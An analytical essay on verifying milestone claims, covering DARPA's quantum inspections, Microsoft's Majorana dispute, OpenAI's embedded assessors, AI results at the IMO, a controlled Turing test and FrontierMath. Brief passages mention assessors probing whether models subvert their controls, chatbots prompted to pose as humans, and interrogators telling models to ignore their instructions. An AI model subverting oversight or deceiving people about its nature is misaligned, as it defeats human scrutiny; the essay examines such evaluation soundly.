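The inspectors are government employees and outside experts under contract. DARPA asks national laboratories and similar government-funded centres not to compete for funding, and invites them to discuss helping with the inspection instead. Contractors on the inspection team cannot have ties in this line of business to a company in the programme, its main subcontractors or its direct competitors, and they must keep what they learn secret.

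Altepeter described his team's job as doing "whatever we can to show that these companies' plans won't work" while remaining honest brokers. In a video quoted by GIXtools' *DARPA backs multiple quantum paths in benchmarking initiative*, he said that if a plan survived, his team would tell the other government agencies that care about quantum computers, but he did not mention telling the public.

DARPA's agreements with companies divide data into two classes. The government can use the first class internally without restriction. A company can put its most sensitive material in the second class, which the inspectors may use only to verify the design. DARPA cannot show that material to anyone outside the agency and the inspection team, or use it for manufacturing, without the company's written permission. Companies probably reveal more under these terms than they otherwise would, but if the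 decisive evidence is in the second class, DARPA cannot publish it to defend its ruling.

The public learns which companies have advanced and what kind of qubit each one uses, but much less about failures. DARPA says it has evaluated more than 20 organisations, but its list of 8 October contains 15. The others may have failed or withdrawn, or they may be waiting for a new contract, because DARPA removes companies from the list between stages. Google joined the six-month Stage A in September 2025, and DARPA still listed it there thirteen months later without giving a reason.

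### What a pass is worth to an outsider

Even the number of companies that began Stage A in 2025 is uncertain. DARPA (2025) put it at "nearly 20". Biometric Update's *The future of DARPA's quantum benchmarking initiative* gives 15, with three more in negotiations, and Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *DARPA's quantum benchmarking push*, counts 16 plus two from an earlier programme. Eleven had reached Stage B by 6 November 2025, according to DARPA's *Stage B Selection* (2025).

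An outsider cannot learn very much from a test that about two thirds of entrants pass. Suppose that 30 companies enter, three of them would eventually build a useful machine, and 20 pass. Even if all three are among the 20, a pass raises an average entrant's chance of success only from 10% to 15%. The next step has been more selective, since only four of the eleven had gone on to Stage C by October 2026. By the same reasoning, passing it could raise a company's chance from 15% to about 41% at most, and that maximum will fall if more of the eleven advance.

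DARPA announced the latest four companies, Atom Computing, Diraq, IBM and IonQ, on 7 October. They joined Microsoft and PsiQuantum, which had come through a pilot programme. *DARPA picks 4 more teams to prove a useful quantum computer* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Micah Stoutimore, who now runs the initiative, called Stage C the point "where we begin moving from plans to proof" and said his team increasingly expected someone to succeed by 2033.

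DARPA's published estimate is that at least one company will more likely than not succeed by then. That is weaker support for any particular company than it sounds. If the six in Stage C had equal and independent chances, 11% each would make at least one success about as likely as not. DARPA notes that different technologies face different obstacles, which is a reason to think the chances are fairly independent.

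Companies tend to present promotion to a later stage as an endorsement. IBM (2026) described the verification process as independent experts determining whether a company can build a fault-tolerant quantum computer, meaning one that keeps working despite errors in its parts. A fault-tolerant computer could still fail the harder half of DARPA's criterion, which IBM's description omits and which requires the computer's answers to be worth more than the computer costs.

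### Microsoft's topological qubit

Microsoft has been in DARPA's final stage longer than IBM, yet physicists dispute whether it has made the kind of qubit its design depends on. Most qubits lose their information easily. Microsoft wants to store it in Majorana zero modes, states that should form in pairs at opposite ends of a very cold superconducting wire. A disturbance at one end should not destroy the information, because the two ends hold it jointly. But ordinary defects in the wire can produce signals very similar to those of Majorana zero modes.

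In 2018 a team led by Leo Kouwenhoven, who worked for Microsoft in the Dutch city of Delft, reported in *Nature* that the conductance of such a wire levelled off at the value theory predicts for Majorana modes. Two physicists, Sergey Frolov and Vincent Mourik, obtained more of the team's data and found that the paper had left out measurements that undermined the claim. The team retracted the paper in March 2021 and apologised for insufficient scientific rigour. Outside experts who reviewed the case found no fabrication, and thought the team had been too excited to notice data that did not fit. The error in Berkeley's claim to element 118, which did involve fraud, also came to light only when someone went back to the raw data.

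On 19 February 2025 Microsoft announced a chip called Majorana 1, describing it as the first quantum processor powered by topological qubits. In a *Nature* paper published the same day, Microsoft's researchers claimed only to have built a device that could measure whether a wire held an even or an odd number of electrons, in a single measurement with an error of about 1%. A topological qubit needs such a measurement, but the researchers acknowledged that the measurements could not by themselves determine whether the states in the wire were topological. The journal's editors wrote, in a note published with the referees' reports, that the results "do not represent evidence for the presence of Majorana zero modes" in these devices.

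The announcement thus differed from the paper in the same way that the headline differed from the theorem in some of OpenAI's mathematical releases. Microsoft replied that the paper was already old. Chetan Nayak, who leads the work, said his team had gone further in the year since submitting it, and in March 2025 he presented new measurements to a large meeting of physicists. Some in the audience found the signal too noisy to be convincing.

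Henry Legg of the University of St Andrews had meanwhile criticised the procedure that Microsoft uses to decide whether a device is in the topological state. He argued that the same device could pass or fail depending on the range of measurements analysed, and that the company's code did not use the definition given in its paper. Microsoft rejected the criticism. In a preprint later that year, its researchers reported that the two kinds of measurement a qubit needs gave stable readings, one for about 15 microseconds and the other for about 12 milliseconds. These results are progress towards a working device, but they do not exclude the ordinary states that critics suspect.

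Microsoft's announcement also mentioned that DARPA had chosen the company for the final phase of the pilot programme. DARPA is judging whether a design could lead to a useful machine by 2033, so its choice does not settle Legg's question about what is inside the devices that exist now. Outsiders cannot tell whether the inspectors have seen data that would satisfy him, or whether they share his doubts and think the approach worth testing anyway, which would be reasonable in a programme that wants to find every plausible route.

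Inspectors who work in confidence can answer a public objection only if they say publicly that they examined it and what they concluded. They can do this without revealing a design. One sentence on whether DARPA's team accepts that the devices contain Majorana modes would help physicists more than another promotion. If that sentence drew on protected data, Microsoft could give permission to publish it.

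### Assessors inside OpenAI

AI companies have also begun to show outsiders confidential evidence, but largely on the companies' own terms. In June 2026 METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement. METR (2026) stated at the top of its report that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. Even if METR reported its findings honestly, a reader could hardly treat such a report as an independent ruling.

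In September Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access". Later that month, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations whose staff would work inside the company: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They will assess safety and will not rule on any milestone, but the terms of their access show what an AI company will currently accept from outside judges.

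Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on them, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest public account of the terms. Transluce's staff get six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' unedited reasoning. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve each person Transluce sends.

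Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives or to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee also receives the full report, so it can compare the published version with the original. But it is part of the claimant's own organisation, so it cannot hear an appeal independently.

The rules on publication are better than METR's were in June. Transluce controls its report, and OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which add that OpenAI cannot request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce and Apollo may both tell readers how such limits affected their conclusions.

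Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, a restriction that would cripple a ruling on capability. OpenAI says such a model produced the Navier–Stokes proof. An assessor under the same terms could examine the system behind a milestone claim and then be unable to tell anyone what it found.

Critics said that the programme fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Talking to employees matters, she said, because they "tell you what you're missing". Apollo must involve OpenAI before it can have a substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list.

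OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Transluce does not dispute the main complaint, since it says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomed the voluntary programme but concluded that it did not fulfil Altman's promise, and that conclusion seems fair.

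A simple way to make confidential evidence less of a problem is to tell readers whether the redactions matter. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers four AI companies, states that the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. Readers still have to trust METR's statement, but if they do, they know that the published reasons are the ones behind its conclusions.

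### AEF-1 and conflicts of interest

Transluce plans to document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators. Under AEF-1, the company being evaluated must not control the evaluator financially or organisationally, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest. A checklist covers whether any evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the company or its direct competitors.

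Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that this question does not cover people who have just left the company, recently consulted for it or hope to join it. Scientific journals usually look further back; *PNAS*, for example, counts interests from the previous 48 months. In METR's assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, and METR correctly answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman links to METR's own disclosures for this, so METR, to its credit, apparently volunteered information that the checklist should have required but did not.

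He also points out that AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose a competitor's stake in them but does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. Goodfire, for example, has ties to two competitors. Anthropic invested in it in 2025, and it now works inside OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Anthropic's stake might make Goodfire harsher towards OpenAI, while its ties to OpenAI might make it more lenient, and we can't assume that these biases cancel out. DARPA's rule against inspectors with ties to competitors would at least have excluded the tie to Anthropic, if a stake counts as an affiliation.

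His other objections concern relatives and friends, donors with undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and the wish to be invited back. The wish to be invited back is the hardest to fix, because disclosing it does not remove it. Transluce expects a second assessment with broader access in early 2027, but it and OpenAI have not settled the details, so Transluce will be writing its first report while OpenAI is still deciding what to let it see next. A contract that guaranteed several rounds of access in advance would reduce this pressure. DARPA's inspectors face little of it because the companies do not choose them.

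People involved with the forum responded to Bak-Coleman's first post, of 28 November, by pointing him to AEF-1. This answered him only partly, since his second post, of 3 December, is about the gaps in that standard. The standard is defensible as a minimum, and a ban on every past tie might leave too few competent evaluators, a problem the element panels also had. But asking evaluators about the last four years and about job offers would exclude nobody. For people whose ties are too close, Bak-Coleman cites a rule of the American heart associations that lets a panel member with a relevant interest join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations that interest affects.

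Public bodies face this problem too. In September 2026 the United Nations acknowledged "conflicts" on its AI panel after Byline Times reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic (Ahmed 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*). Such a discovery does more damage when a panel's evidence is secret, because others can't redo its work and readers have little to rely on except the judges' independence.

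## Contests and wagers that have judged AI achievements

The physicists who checked OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof wrote some of their tests after seeing it. The two sides in a contest or wager are supposed to agree on the task, the judges and the pass mark before anyone knows how the machine will do, so that nobody can fit the standard to the result. At the most prominent recent contest, the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) of July 2025, the AI companies and the organisers had agreed on very little.

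### Two scores of 35 out of 42

The IMO is the leading contest for school-age mathematicians. Contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems, each worth seven points, and must write full proofs. In 2025, 641 students from 112 countries competed on Australia's Sunshine Coast. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported that one of its models had solved five of the six problems perfectly, for 35 points, the minimum for a gold medal that year.

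OpenAI gave the problems to an experimental model itself, without entering the contest, under what it described as the students' rules. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, who said the model worked in two sessions of the usual length, without tools or internet access. Three former IMO medallists then graded each proof independently, according to a news report in Zira Daily. Google DeepMind instead gave its proofs to the IMO's coordinators, who mark the students' papers. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, say that the coordinators used the same criteria as for students, and quote the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirming the score.

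OpenAI's choice of its own graders made little difference, though one would normally trust the contest's markers more, because both companies posted their proofs and anyone who could follow them could mark them. In the online discussion *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, one reader who went through three of the five solutions from each company thought they would most likely all get full marks. The choice of graders would have mattered much more if the proofs had contained gaps, since someone would then have had to decide how many points to deduct for each.

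### The quarrel over the announcement

OpenAI published its result on Saturday 19 July, the day of the closing ceremony. A volunteer grader complained in the blog post *IMO 2025* (2025) that the news came within an hour of the students receiving their medals and took attention away from them.

Google DeepMind waited until Monday to publish its results. Willison quotes its head, Demis Hassabis, as saying that the company waited because the IMO Board had at first asked every AI lab to hold off until independent experts had checked the results and the students had enjoyed their moment. GDN Online reports that the organisers had asked the companies working with them to wait until 28 July, but let them publish on the Monday. OpenAI told the same reporters that a member of the IMO Board had given it permission to publish after the ceremony.

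Both accounts can be true. OpenAI was not one of the cooperating companies, so the Board's request may never have reached it in that form, and one member's permission is not a decision by the Board. A written rule would have settled the matter, but the coordinator who started the online discussion says that no formal agreements or regulations governed AI participation. Cooperating under this informal arrangement also put Google at a disadvantage. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reported that only Google had officially entered, yet OpenAI released its results first.

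Two of the people who marked students' papers also disputed the word "official". One coordinator describes company representatives walking around the closing party with laptops, asking for marks on the spot. When coordinators mark students' papers, they follow confidential marking schemes, hear from the team leaders and consult one another to keep the marks consistent. *IMO 2025* calls claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best" if they rest on a couple of individual graders. Neither account names the company whose proofs were marked at the party, so neither shows that Google's were. Dolinar's public confirmation is good evidence that the IMO stood behind Google's score, but not that the coordinators reached it by the process they use for students.

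### What the organisers could not certify

According to Google's announcement, the IMO confirmed that the company's answers were complete and correct, but its review did not cover the company's "system, processes, or underlying model". Dolinar said in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* that the IMO could not validate the companies' methods, including how much computing power they had used and whether people had helped, or establish whether the results could be reproduced. The graders could therefore vouch for the proofs but not for the claim that a machine had produced them under the same conditions as the students.

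Those conditions can greatly change a score. Scientific American explains that AI systems often generate several solutions and submit the one they judge best, like a team of students who work separately and hand in one paper. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving a problem in one attempt and can reliably recognise a correct proof. With eight independent attempts, its chance of submitting a correct proof rises to 94%.

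The two companies also prepared their systems differently. Luong and Lockhart disclose that Google trained its model on additional theorem-proving data, gave it access to a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems, and put general hints about IMO problems in its instructions. OpenAI said that its model used general-purpose techniques and was not built for the IMO. If so, OpenAI's 35 points were more impressive than Google's, but nobody outside the company could check OpenAI's claim.

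The published scores may also overrepresent good results, because an AI company that tested its model privately and did badly could say nothing. The coordinator noted that students, by contrast, have their marks published even when they get zero on a problem. A contest avoids this problem only if entrants register beforehand and the organisers publish every result.

The medal was a poor measure of ability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had warned before the contest in *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* that the score needed for gold depends only on how the human contestants do. In 2024 Google's systems scored 28 points, one short of that year's gold, after two to three days of computation and with experts translating the problems into formal language. In 2025 the threshold was six points higher. After the contest, Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much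 from the IMO* concluded that the five problems the models solved required no abilities that earlier models had not already shown. The sixth was the only very hard problem, and neither company's model solved it.

### Stricter terms in 2026

IOI's *IC 2025 Jul minutes* (2025) record a committee of the informatics olympiad discussing AI companies that had been invited to compete on site, an idea raised in sponsorship talks. One member cited the "immense backlash" at the IMO as a warning.

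At the 2026 IMO, in Shanghai, companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam, and they had to submit solutions within a set time. AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (2026) attributes two further conditions to Xiaohongshu, a Chinese company also known as RedNote: a ban on any human intervention, and grading by the IMO's organisers. Late release and a deadline make it harder to prepare for particular problems or try indefinitely. Enforcing the ban would require some way to see what happens inside the company during the test, and AFP mentions no inspection.

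Xiaohongshu and Huawei each reported a perfect 42, which seven of the 666 students also achieved. Chen (2026), in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, credited Xiaohongshu with the first perfect score by an AI, but Huawei announced its score the same week. AFP reports that Deedy Das, an investor, gave the problems to four other leading models and said they all scored 42. His test was informal, but if he was right, the contest could no longer be used to rank the best systems.

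The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence, a separate contest, went further and published rules for AI entrants in advance. IOAI (2026) set a registration period from 1 June to 15 July and gave each model six hours on each of two days in August, in parallel with the students' rounds. All the models share one leaderboard. IOAI's *AI Model Track* lets sponsors enter two models free and other organisations one, and charges €25,000 for each additional model, so a rich company could buy several chances at the top place. Entrants may also nominate a jury member, subject to approval, but the jury can only propose decisions, and the olympiad's own committees make the binding ones.

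Research mathematicians have tried a harder format called First Proof, which uses unpublished problems from their own work and forbids human mathematical input. Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, reported on 12 June that the best model solved six of the ten problems in the second round. The headline was soon outdated, because by the end of November AI systems had produced proofs on Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis. The result of a fixed test applies only to the systems that took it, and in this field it can be out of date within months.

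### The rules of the Kapor–Kurzweil wager

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He left many details open, including who the judges should be. In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, a software entrepreneur, bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass the test by 2029. The Long Now Foundation administers the wager. The $20,000 stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002, *Bet 1*).

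Twenty-seven years before the deadline, the two men had to agree on what would count as passing. The rules, published in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (Kurzweil, 2002), set up a committee of three. Each man takes a seat or appoints someone to it, and those two members choose a third with a middle position. If they cannot agree, the foundation chooses. The committee then selects three judges and three human "foils", who compete against the computer to seem human and must be strangers to the judges.

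Each judge interviews all four candidates by text message for two hours each, which comes to 24 hours of interviews for the three judges. The foils try to respond in as human a way as they can, and they and the computer may both invent life stories. The computer then has to pass two tests:

- At least two of the three judges must call it human.
- Each judge ranks the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two foils.

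The ranking matters because a lenient judge could call all four candidates human. Such a judge still has to put somebody last.

These rules are far more precise than anything known about the AGI panel that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on, but they do not specify how many trials the computer must pass. A session consists of at least three trials, each with its own interviews and votes. Suppose each judge independently has a 30% chance of mistaking a certain computer for a human. The computer would fool at least two of three judges in about 22% of trials. Over three trials, it would succeed on this part of the test 52% of the time if it had to pass only one, but 1% of the time if it had to pass all three. The committee would have to set the required number in its detailed procedures before the session.

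Kapor and Kurzweil can agree to change a rule, but only if it proves inconsistent, unfair, impossible to carry out or contrary to Turing's intent. If either man is unavailable, the committee can change it on the same grounds. They may need to change the rule that judges and foils must be people whose intelligence no machine has enhanced, even through an external computer. Read literally, that rule would now exclude almost anyone who uses a chatbot at work.

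Kurzweil needs only one success before the end of 2029, and he or any committee member can call for an early session by paying for it. The foundation need not hold more than two sessions before the final one, which limits how often he can try. In late 2025, participants in Barnett's (2020) forecasting question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, put his chance of winning the bet at 85%.

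### Eugene Goostman and the 30% threshold

In June 2014 the University of Reading announced that a chatbot named Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test at an event in London. The program posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave judges a reason to excuse its poor English and ignorance. After five-minute text conversations, 10 of the 30 judges took it for a human. The organisers required more than 30% for a pass, so it would have failed with one fewer vote.

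The threshold came from a prediction in Turing's 1950 paper, which did not propose it as a pass mark. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning. A machine could fulfil this prediction even if interrogators still identified it correctly in most comparisons with people.

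Kurzweil had bet that a machine would pass the Turing test, so he stood to gain if people accepted the claim. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he nevertheless found the program lacking and posted a transcript of his conversation with it. He had committed himself to two-hour interviews and could hardly accept five-minute ones without looking foolish. He also expected a long period of dubious claims that computers had passed.

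### A controlled Turing test

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego tested modern chatbots much more carefully. They released their first results in 2025 and a longer version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, the following year (Jones and Bergen, 2026). They registered their hypotheses before collecting the data. In each game an interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes, then chose the one that seemed human. An interrogator who cannot tell them apart will choose the AI half the time.

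The researchers ran 1,023 of these games with 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays research participants. They told some models only to convince the interrogator they were human. They gave others a "persona" prompt to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. They had picked this prompt in an earlier trial of five prompts and seven models, so a lucky result there could not carry over into the main study. They also included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, to check that the interrogators were paying attention.

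| AI system | Undergraduates, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | Not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | Not tested | Not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | 28% | 42% | Not tested |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, minimal prompt | 26% | 47% | Not tested |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 17% | 25% | Not tested |
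| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

The percentages measure how often interrogators chose the AI as the human. ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, scored 27%. That is within three points of the threshold used in 2014, which casts doubt on the Goostman claim.

Jones and Bergen counted a system as passing if it did not score significantly below 50%. This criterion treats a failure to find a difference as a pass, so a small study is easier to pass than a large one, a weakness they acknowledge in part. With the minimal prompt, GPT-4.5 won only 42% of its 76 games on Prolific, which was not significantly below chance but would have been over 300 games. Its pass with the persona prompt does not depend on this leniency, because interrogators in both groups chose it significantly more often than the real people.

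Because critics could still object that five minutes is too short, the researchers ran 396 games of 15 minutes with 205 new participants, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. Both persona models passed again. LLaMa's score was nine points lower than in the short games on Prolific, a drop that could easily be due to chance. But the experiment doesn't show what would happen in the wager's two-hour interviews, where a judge would also follow only one conversation at a time.

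The study shows that ordinary people could not pick out suitably prompted models in short conversations. It does not show whether motivated experts could, so the researchers suggest recruiting experts and paying for correct answers. Interrogators were most often right when they typed something strange or told the model to ignore its instructions. Few of them tried either tactic, but a wager's judges presumably would.

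The study also did not settle whether the models are intelligent. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. A witness's lack of some knowledge was one of the reasons that most often led to a correct verdict. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness". He seems to be right, so the test is a poor fit for claims of AGI.

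### FrontierMath and access to the answers

A test can also lose its value if the claimant has seen the questions. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored about 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems on which earlier models had scored about 2%. Readers had reason to think that an independent group, Epoch AI, had written the problems and kept them secret from AI companies.

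In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the questions and solutions, apart from a planned set of 50. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement and did not have it when the benchmark was introduced in November. It disclosed that OpenAI had funded the work around the time of the o3 announcement, but did not mention the access until later. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known of OpenAI's involvement, although the contract allowed Epoch AI to tell them that an AI company was the sponsor.

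None of this proves that OpenAI cheated. An employee denied that the company had used FrontierMath to guide the development of o3, and Epoch AI described a verbal agreement not to train on the problems. In the discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a reader urged Epoch AI to get that agreement in writing and offered to bet that OpenAI would refuse. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes him as saying that Epoch AI "can't vouch for it" until it had tested the model on the held-out problems. Even if OpenAI had behaved perfectly, readers couldn't tell how far to trust the 25% score, because OpenAI's access to the problems had not been disclosed. Evaluators' conflict-of-interest rules now require the kind of disclosure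 that would have warned readers in time.

The hold-out set is only a partial remedy. OpenAI gets the questions for those 50 problems but not the solutions, so it could still hire mathematicians to solve them. The set is also small, so one could use it to detect that a model has memorised most of the answers but might miss a modest advantage. If a model scored 25% on the other 250 problems, its score on the 50 would have to be about 13 points lower before one could confidently rule out chance.

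OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, and it scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it. The difference is not good evidence that the first score was dishonest, and the second test could not establish whether that score had been right, because the two tests differed in several ways. OpenAI had released a different version of the model, the December run had probably used much more computing power, and Epoch AI's problem set had grown from 180 to 290 problems.

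## Which safeguards carry over to AI capability claims

Epoch AI's own test of o3 could not settle whether OpenAI's score had been right, partly because the model had since changed. Judges in older fields rarely have this problem. An atom with 113 protons is always element 113, and a true theorem stays true, so a panel can take ten years and still reach the right answer. A quantum advantage may be lost if rivals find a faster classical method, but the chip's own result does not change.

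A claim to have built an AGI is harder to judge than any of these. It concerns many abilities at once, people disagree about how much of each is enough, and the company may have replaced the system before a panel rules on it. But whether a particular version of the system passed a particular test on a particular date stays fixed. The safeguards from other fields can do a lot to protect a ruling on that, but much less to protect a ruling on whether the system counts as an AGI.

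Each safeguard depended on some condition in its own field, and AI claims meet few of those conditions at present.

| Safeguard | What it relied on elsewhere | Whether AI claims meet that condition |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria fixed beforehand | Agreement about what there was to find or prove | No, because definitions of AGI conflict |
| Members the claimant did not choose | An appointing body that claimants accept | Not yet |
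| Access to evidence | Published data, or a contract that compels disclosure | Only on terms the companies set |
| Fit between test and claim | A claim narrow enough to test in full | Seldom |
| Open challenge | Outsiders who can redo the work | Partly, for models on public release |
| Waiting | An object that stays the same, and a low cost of delay | No |
| Published reasons, revision and credit | Reasons that reveal no secrets, and dated records of who did what | Largely, if companies keep the records |

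### An invented claim

As an invented example, suppose a company says its new system can do most office work. The company and a panel agree that, to pass, the system must be able to complete at least 80% of the tasks in a large catalogue of office work. The panel draws 400 independent tasks at random and keeps them hidden until the test. The system completes 328 of them, or 82%.

A newspaper would probably report a pass. But another 400 tasks would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error is √(0.82 × 0.18 / 400), or about 1.9 percentage points, and the usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, from about 78% to 86%. The system's true success rate could easily be 79%, so the claim remains unproven, though the test has not refuted it either. If the system kept succeeding at the same rate, the panel would need about 1,420 tasks to bring the lower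 end of the interval up to 80%:

*n* = 0.82 × 0.18 × (1.96 / 0.02)² ≈ 1,420

Even that would be a harsh test, because a system whose true rate is 82% would score below 82%, and so fail, about half the time. To give it a 90% chance of passing, the panel would need about 4,000 tasks. A more lenient rule that passed any system completing at least 80% of the 400 tasks would pass a system with a true rate of 79% about a third of the time. The right choice depends on whether a false acceptance or a false rejection would do more harm, and the panel has to make it before seeing the score.

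### Criteria fixed beforehand

Chemists and physicists already agreed that the number of protons defines an element and argued only about what counted as evidence, so Hofmann and colleagues could write criteria for experiments that nobody had yet done. AGI researchers have not yet agreed on what defines AGI.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) proposes five requirements for any definition meant to settle claims. The definition should lead to a test whose outcome competent people would agree on, require breadth across different domains, state whether the system has to set its own goals, name the people or standard for comparison, and keep its meaning over time. OpenAI's charter definition met each requirement only in part. Aguilera Briones then assessed the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive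 tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim succeeded under only one of five kinds of definition. One person did all the scoring, so nobody knows yet whether other assessors would agree.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) offers the most detailed candidate for a criterion. It defines an AGI as an AI at least as versatile and proficient in its thinking as a well-educated adult. The paper measures this in ten domains: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. The domains come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from more than a century of tests of human ability. Each domain counts for 10%, and a total of 100% means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

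This is much closer to a usable criterion than the charter's definition. But Hendrycks and colleagues specify kinds of task instead of a fixed set of questions, and expect people to grade systems by hand, so two panels could give the same system different scores. They concede that equal weights are one choice among many, and that the total can mislead. A system could score 90% while storing no long-term memories, which they compare to amnesia. GPT-5 scored zero on long-term memory storage. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported a related weakness, that AI still struggled to learn from experience in a complex board game.

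The invented test has the same flaw. If its 400 tasks were split equally among ten domains, the system could score 82% by completing 91% of the tasks in nine domains and none in the tenth.

Fourati (2025) objected in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* that Hendrycks's average lets strengths hide failures like this. Fourati recalculated the scores with a series of averages that penalise weak domains increasingly heavily, then combined the results into one figure. GPT-5 fell from 58% (a point above the original paper's total) to 24%, and GPT-4 from 27% to 7%. But the severity of the penalty is also a choice. One of these averages, the geometric mean, multiplies the scores together, so a single zero should reduce it to zero. Fourati prevented this by replacing zeros with a tiny positive number, which gave GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%.

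A panel could avoid averages by requiring a pass in every domain. Suppose a system qualifies in all ten domains, and each domain test has a 95% chance of passing a qualified system. If the tests err independently, the chance of passing all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the panel would wrongly reject about four qualified systems in ten. Each test would need a 99.5% chance of passing a qualified system to bring the overall chance back to 95%. In practice the errors may overlap, which would reduce wrongful rejections, but small samples would make each test less reliable. If the panel divided the 400 invented tasks equally among ten domains, each domain would have 40 tasks, and a score of 82% would have a margin of error of about 12 points either way.

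The criterion also has to state which tools the system may use. Hendrycks and colleagues regard some aids, such as searching outside documents, as workarounds that conceal a weakness. *A bad definition of AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that they have no clear rule for deciding which aids count as workarounds. For instance, GPT-5's ability to reason in writing before it answered might equally count as one. The post adds that a system whose parts are stupid alone but intelligent together could be a real AGI and still fail to meet their definition.

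*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing the whole system with its built-in tools. It acknowledges that a model's apparent intelligence then depends on the software around it. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 differ by 37 points, which suggests how large that effect can be.

The framework by Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind also has ten parts, but they are not the same ten. It has separate parts for attention, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking), and Burnell and colleagues say that all three lack good tests. They compare a system with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, and treat a score above the median in every part as a match for at least half of that sample. Hendrycks and colleagues describe their 100% as mastery across all the domains, which is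 a much higher standard. A company's system could therefore pass under one framework and fail under the other. If Google DeepMind ever claims to have built an AGI, its framework will raise the same doubt as the element criteria that Glenn Seaborg helped to write in 1976, because a claimant will have helped to set the standard.

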